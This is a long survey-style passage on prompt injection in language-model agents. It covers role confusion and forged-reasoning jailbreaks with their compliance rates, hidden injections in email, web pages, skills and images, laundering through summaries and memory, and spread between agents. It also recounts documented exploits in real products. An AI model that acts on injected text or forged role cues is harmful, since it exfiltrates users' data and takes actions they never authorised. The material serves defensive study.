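An attacker can also imitate the way a trusted role writes, which leaves nothing in the text to escape. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models identify roles mainly by writing style. They use the term role confusion for a model's tendency to treat text as belonging to the role it sounds like, regardless of its tag.

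In their main experiment, Ye and colleagues imitated the target model's reasoning. A model acts on the conclusions of its reasoning, so text that passes for that reasoning strongly influences its output. For each of 313 harmful requests, they had another model write a short passage in the target's reasoning style, concluding that the request was allowed. They then sent the request and the forged reasoning together in a user message.

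The six targets, all OpenAI models from 2025, complied with at most 4 per cent of requests that came alone or with standard jailbreaks. Forged reasoning raised the average compliance rate to about 60 per cent. The rate was above 80 per cent for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and between 17 and 52 per cent for the three GPT-5 models.

The method also worked on agents. Ye and colleagues asked each model to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of passwords. Most models obeyed no more than 2 per cent of the time, but gpt-oss-20b obeyed 26 per cent of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56 and 70 per cent.

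The quality of the argument made little difference. Forged reasoning that allowed a request on absurd grounds, such as the colour of the user's shirt or the time of day, worked 60 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for more plausible justifications. Style mattered much more, as the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent when another model rewrote the forgeries in ordinary prose but kept their arguments.

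Ye and colleagues also removed features of the style one at a time. Changing "we" and "us" to the third person reduced the success rate from 61 to 58 per cent. Replacing the phrase "The user", with which this reasoning often begins, reduced it to 42 per cent, and turning the clipped fragments into full sentences reduced it to 26 per cent. They attribute these results to gpt-oss-20b alone, but the starting rate of 61 per cent matches the average for all six models, and elsewhere they report more than 80 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. The order of the effects is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

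### What role probes measure

These attacks do not show whether a model mistakes the source of the text or identifies it correctly and obeys anyway. To find out, Ye and colleagues trained role probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate a token's role from its hidden state h. For each role r, the probe learns a vector wᵣ and a number bᵣ, and computes:

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / (the sum of exp(wₖ · h + bₖ) over all roles k)

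This is the same softmax function that attention uses. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the user role "Userness" and the probability for reasoning "CoTness", after "chain of thought".

Real conversations would be poor training data for such a probe, because text in user tags also sounds like a user. The team instead took 250 passages of web text and wrapped each one in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probe could learn only what the tags do to the hidden states.

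They then applied the probes to a conversation in which gpt-oss-20b gives advice on growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85 per cent for CoTness. Without any tags it scored 83 per cent, although the probe had learned only from tags. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, as if an attacker had typed it, the reasoning still scored 85 per cent for CoTness and only 2 per cent for Userness.

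Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 200 conversations and four open models. They measured the Userness of text that people had written to a chatbot, both under user tags and under tool tags, where a fake request in a web page would appear. The table gives the averages as percentages.

| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Probability of the tool role under tool tags |
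|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

Changing the tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points. If the tags alone determined the score, Userness under tool tags would be close to zero.

Position was the important cue for the system role. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the window scored almost 100 per cent for the system role, but a real system prompt with correct tags scored about 5 per cent when Ye and colleagues placed it 100 tokens into a scrambled conversation.

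### From a high score to a successful attack

Role confusion matters for security only if it affects what the model does. To test whether it does, Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b only to summarise web pages, in which they had hidden a command to upload a file of passwords. They kept the command the same and surrounded it with 212 different framings. Some stated that the user had written the command, some copied the message headers of other models, and some gave no indication of a role.

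Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the group where the command had the lowest Userness and 70 per cent in the group with the highest. Framings that claimed to come from the user made up 24 per cent of all framings but all of the top 5 per cent by Userness. The score predicted success even among framings that claimed the same role. In the team's statistical model, a 10-point rise in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

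Similarly, across 626 attempts with the original and reworded forged reasoning, the success rate rose from 9 per cent in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90 per cent in the group with the highest.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) provides some independent support. Gupta and Tembey, who work for the security company Operant AI, adapted role probes to two other models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. Their probes measured resemblance to system text instead of user text. They calculated the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For successful attacks, this was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, and for failed attacks it was 0.63 and 0.76. A different method, which measures how far attention moves away from the user's task, identified successful attacks better, at 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma.

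### Perceiving a role or remembering an attack

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could resist a command hidden in a web page. With role perception, the model recognises that the page is tool output and treats any command in it as information, however the command is phrased. With attack memorisation, the model recognises that the command resembles attacks in its training, such as requests to upload a password file, and refuses.

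The difference between role perception and memorisation matters most for new attacks. Role perception would still work on them, but memorisation fails when the wording is unfamiliar enough. Memorisation can also make a model less useful, because the model may distrust a file that the user had a good reason to upload. Similarly, a model that learned to distrust anything resembling forged reasoning would have to distrust its own reasoning.

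Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist by memorisation. The experiment with agents fits this, since most models ignored the plain command but followed it when it came with forged reasoning. But the experiment doesn't rule out a mixture, in which the model registers the tag but other cues outweigh it.

Edelman and colleagues found that models use a mixture of style and structure to judge whose words they are reading. They asked models whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result, and tried to mislead them in two ways. Some messages contained text that sounded like several different roles. Others contained random web text with imitation tags, so that only the apparent structure was misleading. Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never wrong about the first kind but often wrong about the second, whereas GPT-5.4 was wrong more often about the first. Style is therefore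 not the dominant cue in every model.

Finding the last real special token and reading the role name after it always gives the correct answer. Edelman and colleagues argue that even a two-layer transformer could apply this rule. But unless training includes attacks, style and imitation structure predict the role almost as well, so training doesn't force the model to learn the rule. When they trained Qwen3.5-27B to ignore misleading style, it became only slightly better at ignoring imitation tags, and training it to ignore imitation tags did not help it ignore misleading style.

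### How far the probe evidence goes

The four models that Ye and colleagues probed have between 20 and 120 billion parameters. Probing requires access to hidden states, so they could test closed models such as GPT-5 only by attacking them. Forged reasoning also succeeded against GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2 and MiniMax-M2, in 74 to 92 per cent of attempts. The attack therefore works on many models, but their hidden states may not all confuse roles in the same way. The increase from 2 to 70 per cent comes only from gpt-oss-20b, which was also the model most vulnerable to ordinary injections.

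The probes are linear, so they detect a role only if it corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. A CoTness score of 85 per cent shows that forged and real reasoning overlap along that direction, but the model could still store the tag's information in another direction or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Under the assumptions of Nikolaou and colleagues' injectivity theorem, two prompts that differ only in their tags almost always produce different final states, though the theorem doesn't show whether the model uses that difference.

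Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it also identified roles correctly in real conversations. This check is sensible, but the style of the text matches its role tags in real conversations, so the check could favour probes that respond to style. Edelman and colleagues found that probes trained on whole artificial conversations made of random tokens detected attacks much more reliably than probes trained on single messages, like those of Ye and colleagues. The better probes still classified parts of the tool results as user text when an attack succeeded, which supports the idea of role confusion.

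A probe can also detect something that has no effect on the model's behaviour. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) trained probes on four open models, and the probes identified the source of a text with 97.5 to 100 per cent accuracy. They were nearly as accurate at layer 0, the start of the network, which suggests that they were mostly detecting format and position. Pushing the hidden states along the probes' directions did not change whether the model mentioned a particular tool in any of 1,895 trials. The paper is a correction that withdraws the main claims of its first version, so its results need independent confirmation.

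Ye and colleagues showed that their scores predict behaviour, and they changed the scores by changing the text. But rewording a forgery may have other effects, and they did not alter the hidden states directly to see whether the attack then failed. They have strong evidence that role confusion contributes to successful attacks, but their broader claim, that the model cannot distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that actually has that role, goes further than the evidence.

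The security expert Schneier (2026) described the finding more cautiously in his post *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*. He wrote that models learn to recognise the style of text in each role "and not just the tags", which also fits Edelman and colleagues' results.

### Moving the same instruction between roles

Another way to test whether tags matter is to move an instruction from one role to another and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Ye and colleagues cite earlier studies, by Zhang, Geng and their colleagues, in which the output often stayed the same, and argue that this is because models do not register the swap.

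In most real conversations, a system prompt differs from a user message in position and wording as well as in its tag. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied these separately. They had Claude Opus 5 write 1,080 small tasks and reviewed them. Each task contained conflicting instructions, such as two different ways to format the names in a file. They then collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models.

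The system role gave little protection in the Qwen models. When an instruction in the system message conflicted with a later one from the user, a tool or a saved note, the Qwen 3 models followed the system message 6 to 17 per cent of the time, and the Qwen 3.5 models followed it 12 to 42 per cent of the time. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b to follow the instruction hierarchy, and they followed the developer's instruction 63 and 76 per cent of the time, respectively. These figures exclude replies that followed none of the instructions.

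In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed a developer's policy less often when the policy was at the start of the system message than when the same text was at the start of a user message with a label naming its source. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 points. The layout may matter more than the role here, because these models' formats also put tool descriptions in the system or developer message. The difference disappeared in formatting tasks, which had no tools.

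The tag had a clear effect in one experiment. When Laddha and colleagues put the policy last, the gpt-oss models followed it about 88 per cent of the time under the developer tag, but only 54 to 63 per cent of the time when it was labelled text under the user tag. By Ye and colleagues' account, a late system message should have little authority, because the model does not register it as system text. The experiments differ, since Ye and colleagues measured the system role and gpt-oss has a separate developer role, but the result is still evidence that at least these models can use a tag when position and wording stay almost the same.

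Models can also recognise a hostile instruction and still fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey describe a study by Dong and colleagues (2026) of 634 steps in which an agent running on Qwen3-8B had read an injection and a probe detected it. In 47 per cent of those steps, the model explicitly mentioned the risk and then took no defensive action. Better role perception alone would not prevent those failures. Users may not notice them, because in Laddha and colleagues' tests with two conflicting instructions, at most 3 per cent of the replies that followed one of them mentioned a conflict or expressed doubt.

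## What can untrusted text do once it is in the window?

Prompt injection is an attack in which text without authority gets a model to act as if the text had authority. For example, a supplier could add a paragraph to its quote telling the buyer's AI purchasing assistant to send the supplier its competitors' quotes. Models sometimes mistake such text for the user's, and sometimes recognise its source but obey it anyway. The damage depends on the application around the model and on how long the text, or something derived from it, stays in use.

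### Where the term comes from

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a text into French. The text contained instructions to ignore the request and print a different phrase, and GPT-3 printed the phrase, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" because the attack resembles SQL injection.

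Databases prevent SQL injection by accepting the command and the data separately. Willison hoped language models would offer something similar, but a reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate fields for instructions and input and still followed instructions in the input. In an April 2023 update, Willison called such a separation "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current architecture.

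In these early attacks, the attacker typed directly into the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts the text in a web page, email or other content that the application will load for somebody else. The paper demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4-based chat assistant and on code-completion tools. Here the victim is the user. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (*The Promptware Kill Chain*, 2026) point out that a single page can affect everyone whose application loads it.

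The same words can be an attack in one task and a legitimate instruction in another. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send the completed report to a certain address. The instruction is legitimate if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but if the user asked for a summary, it is only text to summarise. A filter that sees only the document can't distinguish these cases.

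### Four conditions for harm

Suppose Supplier C's email includes a paragraph addressed to the assistant, claiming that company policy requires it to forward all competing quotes to an address at Supplier C for checking. This can do harm only if the application loads the paragraph into the context window, the paragraph changes what the model does next, the assistant has a capability that the attacker can abuse, and nothing stops the action.

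The application loads the paragraph because the manager asked for a comparison of all the quotes in the inbox. If the manager had asked only about Supplier B's delivery time, the assistant might never have opened the email.

Without the paragraph, the probability that the assistant forwards the quotes is close to zero. Suppose the paragraph raises it to 3 per cent. The manager could test the assistant ten times without seeing a problem. But if Supplier C sent the same email to 200 companies that use the same assistant, it could expect about six of the assistants to forward their companies' quotes.

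The assistant can send email, which this attack requires. If it could only read, the paragraph could still distort the recommendation. Some capabilities are less obvious because they belong to the software that displays the model's output. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a flaw in an email assistant that a request to summarise recent mail could trigger. One hostile email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of others, including financial and medical messages, to the attacker's Google Form. The application displayed images in the assistant's replies, and loading an image means requesting a web address, which can carry data. Superhuman has issued a fix.

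Chang and colleagues describe a similar attack that used a spreadsheet. When the user asked about one customer, the model's reply included data from other rows, encoded as control characters. The model only wrote text, but the terminal program on the user's Mac interpreted these characters and sent the data out in a network request.

Many agents ask a person to approve risky actions, but this protection can be missing or fail. In 2025, Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* showed that injected text could make Manus, a general-purpose agent, open its machine to the internet without anyone's confirmation. The security company Trail of Bits reports bypassing the human approval step for system commands on three agent platforms.

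### Routes into the window

Anything an application loads can contain an injection. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on a web page affected Bing's assistant even when visitors to the page could not see them. Email is an easier route because the attacker chooses the recipient. In *stealing emails via prompt injections*, Heinzelmann and Port (2025) tested an AI email client for Gmail by hiding an injection in the HTML of a message. The model followed it even if the user never interacted with that message. Users can also introduce an injection themselves by copying text from an attacker's website and pasting it into the chat, where it arrives under the user's role.

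Tool descriptions load before the user types anything, and in the supplier example they have the system role. If an outside company writes one of these descriptions, its words enter the part of the window that the model is trained to rank highest. Skills that an agent loads create a similar risk. Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration that added invisible instructions to a legitimate skill from a collection curated by OpenAI. When a user invoked the altered skill in Claude, the hidden text directed the model to run a command.

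The hidden text in that skill consisted of Unicode characters that most programs do not display. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, still processes these characters, so the model receives text that a person reviewing the file cannot see. On a web page, an attacker can get a similar result by positioning text outside the visible area or matching its colour to the background.

Images can also hide instructions. Trail of Bits showed that several products, including Google Assistant, resize images in a way that can reveal instructions not noticeable in the original. Someone who checks the original file would therefore not see what the model receives.

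A person may also see the text without understanding it. In another of Chang and colleagues' cases, a PDF with setup instructions contained a destructive command. Claude rejected the command in plain form but decoded and carried out an encoded version.

### How injections differ

Chang and colleagues classify injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories. The table applies them to the supplier example.

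| Dimension | One category | The other category |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The application treats Supplier C's email as untrusted | The text comes from a colleague's account, which the application trusts |
| Fragmentation | One email contains the whole attack | The email contains one half and Supplier C's website the other |
| Visibility | The manager can see the paragraph | The paragraph is invisible on screen |
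| Interpretability | The paragraph is in plain English | Someone has to decode it |
| Conditionality | It asks for immediate action | It applies only if the manager places an order |
| Agent state | It affects only this task | It asks the assistant to save a rule for future purchases |
| Topic | It advertises an unrelated product | It changes a price in the comparison |
| Effect | It adds an action, such as forwarding the quotes | It changes only what the assistant writes |
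| Original task | The manager gets no comparison, or a wrong one | The manager gets a correct comparison, and Supplier C gets the quotes |

These differences determine who could notice an attack. If the assistant delivers a correct comparison and also forwards the quotes, the manager has no reason to look for a problem. If the paragraph only makes the assistant list a lower price for Supplier C, a monitor for unexpected tool calls will find none.

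Tests of prompt injection often leave out the less common combinations. Chang and colleagues examined nine benchmarks and found that 19 of the 144 possible pairs of categories never appeared. Of the 36 pairs that combine two entries from the right-hand column, 15 were missing. Large benchmarks can have these gaps too. One of the nine contains 208,095 attacks on an email assistant but only four scenarios.

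To see whether the gaps matter, Chang and colleagues took 40 attacks in a simulated office, all of which GPT-5.6 Luna had resisted. They had another model rewrite each attack so that it was conditional, stayed on the user's topic and changed only content. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded. The team chose Luna partly because it had resisted every original, so its starting rate of zero is not typical of other models. But the result shows that a model that resists every injection of one kind can still fail against another.

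### What attackers have tried on the open web

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a search for injections in Common Crawl, an archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google searched for phrases typical of injections, used Gemini to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection.

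The real injections included pranks that change an assistant's tone, requests to add context to summaries, attempts to make assistants promote a business, and text meant to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and others were instructions to delete the user's files. Google found little sophistication and judged that many were experiments by individual website owners. Malicious injections increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the increase could be only a few pages. The search also excluded most social media and could miss injections with unusual wording.

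*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found injections on thousands of web pages, most of which used a small set of recurring templates. This fits Google's description of unsophisticated attempts.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two campaigns by real attackers. In one, a site posed as documentation for a Python library and filled its code with keywords to rank highly in search results. Text hidden from visitors and metadata meant for search engines contained instructions for agents to fix an error by buying a licence key for 3 dollars. The site also offered the fake key to human developers. The other campaign used a copy of the site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with instructions for models to treat the copy as the official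 site.

Zscaler tested the payment scam on an agent that had payment tools, no spending limit and no real money. The agent paid when it ran on 4 of the 26 models. In the DeBank test, no model trusted the fake site when the real one was also in the window. When the real site was absent, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. This resembles the effect of rival statements, but here the competing text helped the models reach the right answer.

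These results come from Zscaler's own sandbox, although the company describes them as "measurable real-world impact". The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small sum the site requested, so nobody has confirmed that an agent paid the scammer outside the sandbox. Zscaler's research director told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

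### What researchers have shown in products

Researchers have demonstrated more capable attacks than those found on the open web. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how Salt Labs, a security research group, tested the connection between the AI agent Manus and Gmail. Manus recognised a hidden instruction in an email and warned the user. The researchers then encoded a harmless piece of JavaScript in an unusual way. Manus ran the code while trying to decode the email, and warned the user only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works. The test showed that text in an email could run as code on the agent's server, but it stole nothing.

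In one case, the injection was in a public bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When the user asked an agent to deal with the report, the agent copied information from the user's private projects into a public one. Chang and colleagues point out that this attack stayed within the workflow the user had authorised. Trail of Bits found four ways to make the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser send out private Gmail data.

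The lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because in several of these cases the assistant completed the user's task correctly, and a victim might never learn of the attack. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

### The text returns at every turn

An injection that fails at first stays in the window. The application resends Supplier C's email with every later message and every tool call, and the model could follow the paragraph at any of them. If the probability is p each time and the attempts are independent, the probability that the model follows it at least once in n calls is:

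1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an injected paragraph has a 3 per cent chance of succeeding on each call, and the calls are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 calls is 46 per cent. Real attempts are not independent. A refusal in the model's earlier reply may make another refusal more likely, while a change of subject may make the paragraph seem more relevant.

An attacker can also write an injection that takes effect only after a later event, such as the manager asking the assistant to place an order. The assistant would behave normally throughout the comparison, so a test at that stage would find nothing. Brodt and colleagues describe attacks triggered by an ordinary phrase, such as the user's thanks.

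### A summary can change who seems to have spoken

When an agent compacts its window, the content of hostile text may survive in the summary without a record of its source. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested how this happens in nine coding agents. Five of them turn the conversation into one string before summarising it and mark each message with a text label, such as the word "User" in brackets. They do not escape labels that appear inside files and web pages, so a hostile page can include a line that looks like a message from the user, much like the forged role tags discussed earlier.

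Dabirsiaghi planted a line of this kind in a tool result, making it look as if the user had approved certain commands in advance. Three models each produced five summaries for each of nine agents. In the five agents that use text labels, 87 to 100 per cent of the summaries recorded the approval as the user's own. The other four agents pass each message to the summariser with its role attached, and none of their summaries made this mistake. Those summaries often included the planted text, but as something the agent had read in a document.

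Summarising again did not correct the error. Dabirsiaghi compacted 18 conversations five times in a row with pi, one of the five vulnerable agents. The false claim appeared as the user's own in 67 per cent of them after the first round and in the same 67 per cent after the last.

In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In every one, the software inserted the finished summary as a user message. Codex was one of the four agents that passed Dabirsiaghi's test, so its summariser can distinguish tool output from other text. Its summary still combines material from the user, the documents and any attacker in a single message under the user's role.

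This matters for security systems that read the user's request to decide what an agent may do. Progent, for example, turns the request into a list of permitted actions. In one of Fei and colleagues' tests, a user had already given the account for a rent payment, and an attacker's notice stated a different account as plain information. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed a payment to the attacker's account, but those derived from the summary allowed it in 91 per cent of cases with one method and 59 per cent with another.

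Fei and colleagues had modified Progent to derive new permissions for every request instead of once per session, as its standard versions do. They did this because agents completed only 12 per cent of later tasks with fixed permissions, compared with 68 per cent with fresh ones. The result therefore applies to this more useful setup, not to Progent as its developers supply it.

The summarising models usually flagged injected instructions but rarely flagged the false account number. Fei and colleagues proved that this difference is to be expected. Let p_L be the probability that a system permits a payment to the account in a legitimate notice, and p_A the probability that it permits one to the account in an attacker's notice. If the system sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it, then:

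p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the text the system reads when a notice is legitimate and when it is forged. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.1, a system that accepts 95 per cent of legitimate notices must accept at least 85 per cent of forged ones. If the attacker exactly copies the usual format and a plausible account number, TV is 0 and the system accepts both equally often. Injected instructions are easier to detect because ordinary notices do not contain instructions for a model.

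### Stored memory and files

An injection can outlast the conversation if the agent saves it. Greshake and colleagues warned of this in 2023, and researchers have since demonstrated it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. As Chang and colleagues describe it, the injection was in an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document as requested and then asked whether the summary was helpful. Either answer caused Copilot to store in its memory a malicious instruction that influenced later conversations.

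Files that an agent reads at the start of each session can serve the same purpose. Fei and colleagues note that a coding agent may be able to edit its project instructions, which the application then loads as a user message in the next session. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists a flaw in the coding agent Amp that let injected text change the agent's configuration and run commands. Amp's developers have fixed it.

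Dabirsiaghi measured how closely an agent follows a false memory. He gave a fresh agent a summary as its memory and a task that required editing a particular file. The agent's plan avoided the file in 98 per cent of runs when the user had really forbidden changes to it, 92 per cent when the prohibition came from planted text, and 6 per cent when there was no prohibition. An attacker could use a planted prohibition to keep a code review away from a file that contains malicious code.

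False approvals to run a command were less reliable. In a window of about 26,000 tokens, the agent ran the attacker's command in five out of five runs, but at 263,000 tokens it did so in two out of five. Real approvals from the user produced the same results, so the agent was not detecting the forgery. When Dabirsiaghi ran the whole attack in the actual pi program, the command ran about half the time, because the summary sometimes included the agent's earlier suspicions. A command that would have stolen passwords never ran.

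These are small tests by one author at a security company, mostly on staged conversations, with an agent that had no approval step or sandbox. The comparison between planted and real instructions is more informative than the exact rates.

Chang and colleagues describe two newer benchmarks that test stored memory directly. In Sleeper Memory, the user's task concerns a document that contains planted instructions, but the attacker's goal is unrelated to that task. In Trojan Hippo, the stored text stays dormant until the user raises a related subject in a later session. Trojan Hippo has only five distinct attack texts, so it covers few of the ways an attacker could phrase an attack.

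### Spread to other agents

Agents also pass text to each other. When Claude Code sends a second instance of the model to do research, the main agent receives only the second instance's summary. If the second instance read a hostile page, the page's content could reach the main agent as a research finding, without the original wording that might have looked suspicious.

An injected message could spread between companies through their email assistants. Greshake and colleagues described how it could tell an assistant to send copies of the message to other people, whose assistants would read it and do the same. If each affected assistant writes to k others, and each of those follows the instruction with probability p, one affected assistant leads to k · p new ones on average. With 20 recipients and a probability of 2 per cent, this is 0.4, and the chain soon dies out. At 10 per cent it is 2,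 and the number of newly affected assistants doubles with each step. Making models somewhat harder to fool could therefore stop a message that would otherwise spread widely. This calculation is simplified, because real contacts overlap and a hostile email may reach the same assistant repeatedly.

Brodt and colleagues compare such attacks to malware and divide them into seven stages, including persistence in memory and movement to other systems. They reviewed 36 studies and incidents and found that early attacks involved three stages, while recent ones involved up to five. They give two counts of attacks that reached four or more stages, at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction. Because the team selected prominent cases, neither count shows how common such attacks are.

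### Why deleting the original may not be enough

Suppose the purchasing company discovers Supplier C's paragraph and deletes the email. The application's transcript still contains a copy, because the assistant opened the email. If the company removes that copy too, the replies the model wrote while the paragraph was in its window remain, and they continue to influence later answers. A summary, a saved rule or another agent's notes may also contain the same claim in different words, which a search for the original sentence would not find.

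To reliably undo the email's effect, the application would need to have a record of everything the model wrote after reading the email, or return to a state saved before that point. Neither would take back quotes the assistant had already forwarded.

Leaving the attacker's details out of a summary is not enough either. Fei and colleagues tried a compaction prompt that left out identifiers such as account numbers. The permissions derived afterwards still allowed the attacker's transfer in 41 per cent of banking episodes, because permissions that name no recipient can allow a payment to anyone.

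## Does untrusted text matter if the model obeys none of its instructions?

Suppose Supplier C's quote contains no instructions for the assistant. It gives a price and a delivery time, and claims that the company delivered 99 per cent of last year's orders on time, when the true figure is 71 per cent. The manager asked for a comparison, so the assistant has to read this claim and give it some weight. Because the new office opens in five weeks, the assistant might reasonably recommend C over the cheaper Supplier A. It would have attributed the text to the right source and followed only the manager's instructions, but the false claim would still have changed its recommendation.

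This is not prompt injection, because the assistant never treats the sentence as an instruction. A filter for hidden commands would not catch it. Fei and colleagues' bound implies that a model that sees only the quotes cannot favour honest suppliers over dishonest ones who describe their records in the same words.

### Noninterference

Computer security has a strict definition of the absence of influence. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called one group of users noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does with certain commands affects what the second group sees. They modelled a computer as a machine that receives a sequence w of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it. Let outᵤ(w) be what user u sees after the whole sequence, and let w∖G be the same sequence without the commands from group G. Then G does not interfere with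 another group, G′, if for every sequence w and every user u in G′:

outᵤ(w) = outᵤ(w∖G)

In the supplier example, G is the three suppliers and u is the manager. The condition requires that deleting all the suppliers' emails leave the manager's answer unchanged. Because a language model samples its output, this means every possible answer must be as probable with the emails as without them.

### Why a useful answer can't have this property

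An assistant that met this condition could not compare quotes. Suppose A is the right choice if Supplier A's email offers delivery in four weeks, and C is the right choice if it offers delivery in eight. If the email has no influence, the assistant recommends A with the same probability p in both cases. It is right with probability p in the first case and at most 1 − p in the second, so if the two cases are equally likely, it is right at most half the time. If asked which of ten equally likely delivery times the email gives, it would be right at most one time in ten.

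Developers usually put text into a prompt because they want it to affect the output. *Sightline* (2026) studied calls to language models in 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that only 12 to 14 per cent of the inserted inputs did not reach the output.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, define a weaker property that leaves room for useful work. Let o be the attacker's document and o₀ a harmless one, and let L(o) be the information in a document that the application's policy allows the agent to use. "Bad" is a forbidden event, such as sending a file to an outside address. The property requires that, whenever L(o) = L(o₀):

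|P(bad | o) − P(bad | o₀)| ≤ ε

Two documents with the same permitted content must therefore lead to the forbidden event with almost the same probability. A quote can shape the summary, but a command hidden in it must not make the agent more likely to forward files. The definition does not cover the false delivery record, because the agent is allowed to use delivery records and changing one changes the permitted content L.

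An application can enforce the strict property for chosen outputs, such as which tools the agent calls, by fixing them before the model reads any untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a noninterference theorem for agents' plans, but untrusted data can still pass the checks if a plan explicitly endorses it. Other designs also limit their claims about the content of answers. *PACE* (2026), which controls agents' tool calls, uses noninterference as a standard for comparison but does not claim to achieve it. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) leaves out of scope any harmful text inside a message to an authorised recipient.

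Actions also can't always be separated from content. If the manager asks the assistant to order from the best supplier, the application can decide in advance that the assistant will use the ordering tool, but the quotes still determine which supplier gets the order.

### What one false document does

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests this kind of influence on research agents, which search a collection of documents and combine what they find. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier held a current safety certification on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. To find the answer, the agent has to combine a supplier directory, certification records and shipping records. A second set of records leads to the same answer. The second version of each task adds one ordinary-looking document that directly states a wrong answer. In the supplier task, it is a short trade publication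 review that names a different company.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each version, averaged over three runs. The last column shows how often the model gave the false answer with the false document present, counting only the tasks it solved without that document.

| Model | Without the false document | With it | Gave the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
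| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

All the true records were still available, but agents that gave the false answer searched less and read fewer of them. Some gave it even after a search had returned evidence that ruled it out. Instructing the agents to verify claims reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

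*DRNOISE* uses a simple model to show how a capable agent can fail this badly. Suppose an agent always answers correctly once it has found a contradiction, but has to complete m steps to find one. If it stops with probability s at each step because it already has an answer, it gives the false answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ. With s = 0.2 and m = 5, this is 67 per cent. Allowing the agent more searches doesn't help, because it has already stopped.

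The test favours the falsehood because the false answer is in one sentence, while the true one is spread over several records. A false quote might do less damage if the context window also contained an equally direct true statement. In Zscaler's test with a fake copy of a financial site, no model treated the copy as genuine when the real site was also in its window.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, studied agents that write long reports. For each of 100 research tasks, they invented a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it in the style of papers, news articles, blogs or posts. The documents contained no instructions. Without these documents in the search results, none of the agents' reports endorsed the false conclusions. With one document in the results, an average of 54.7 per cent of reports endorsed the false conclusion.

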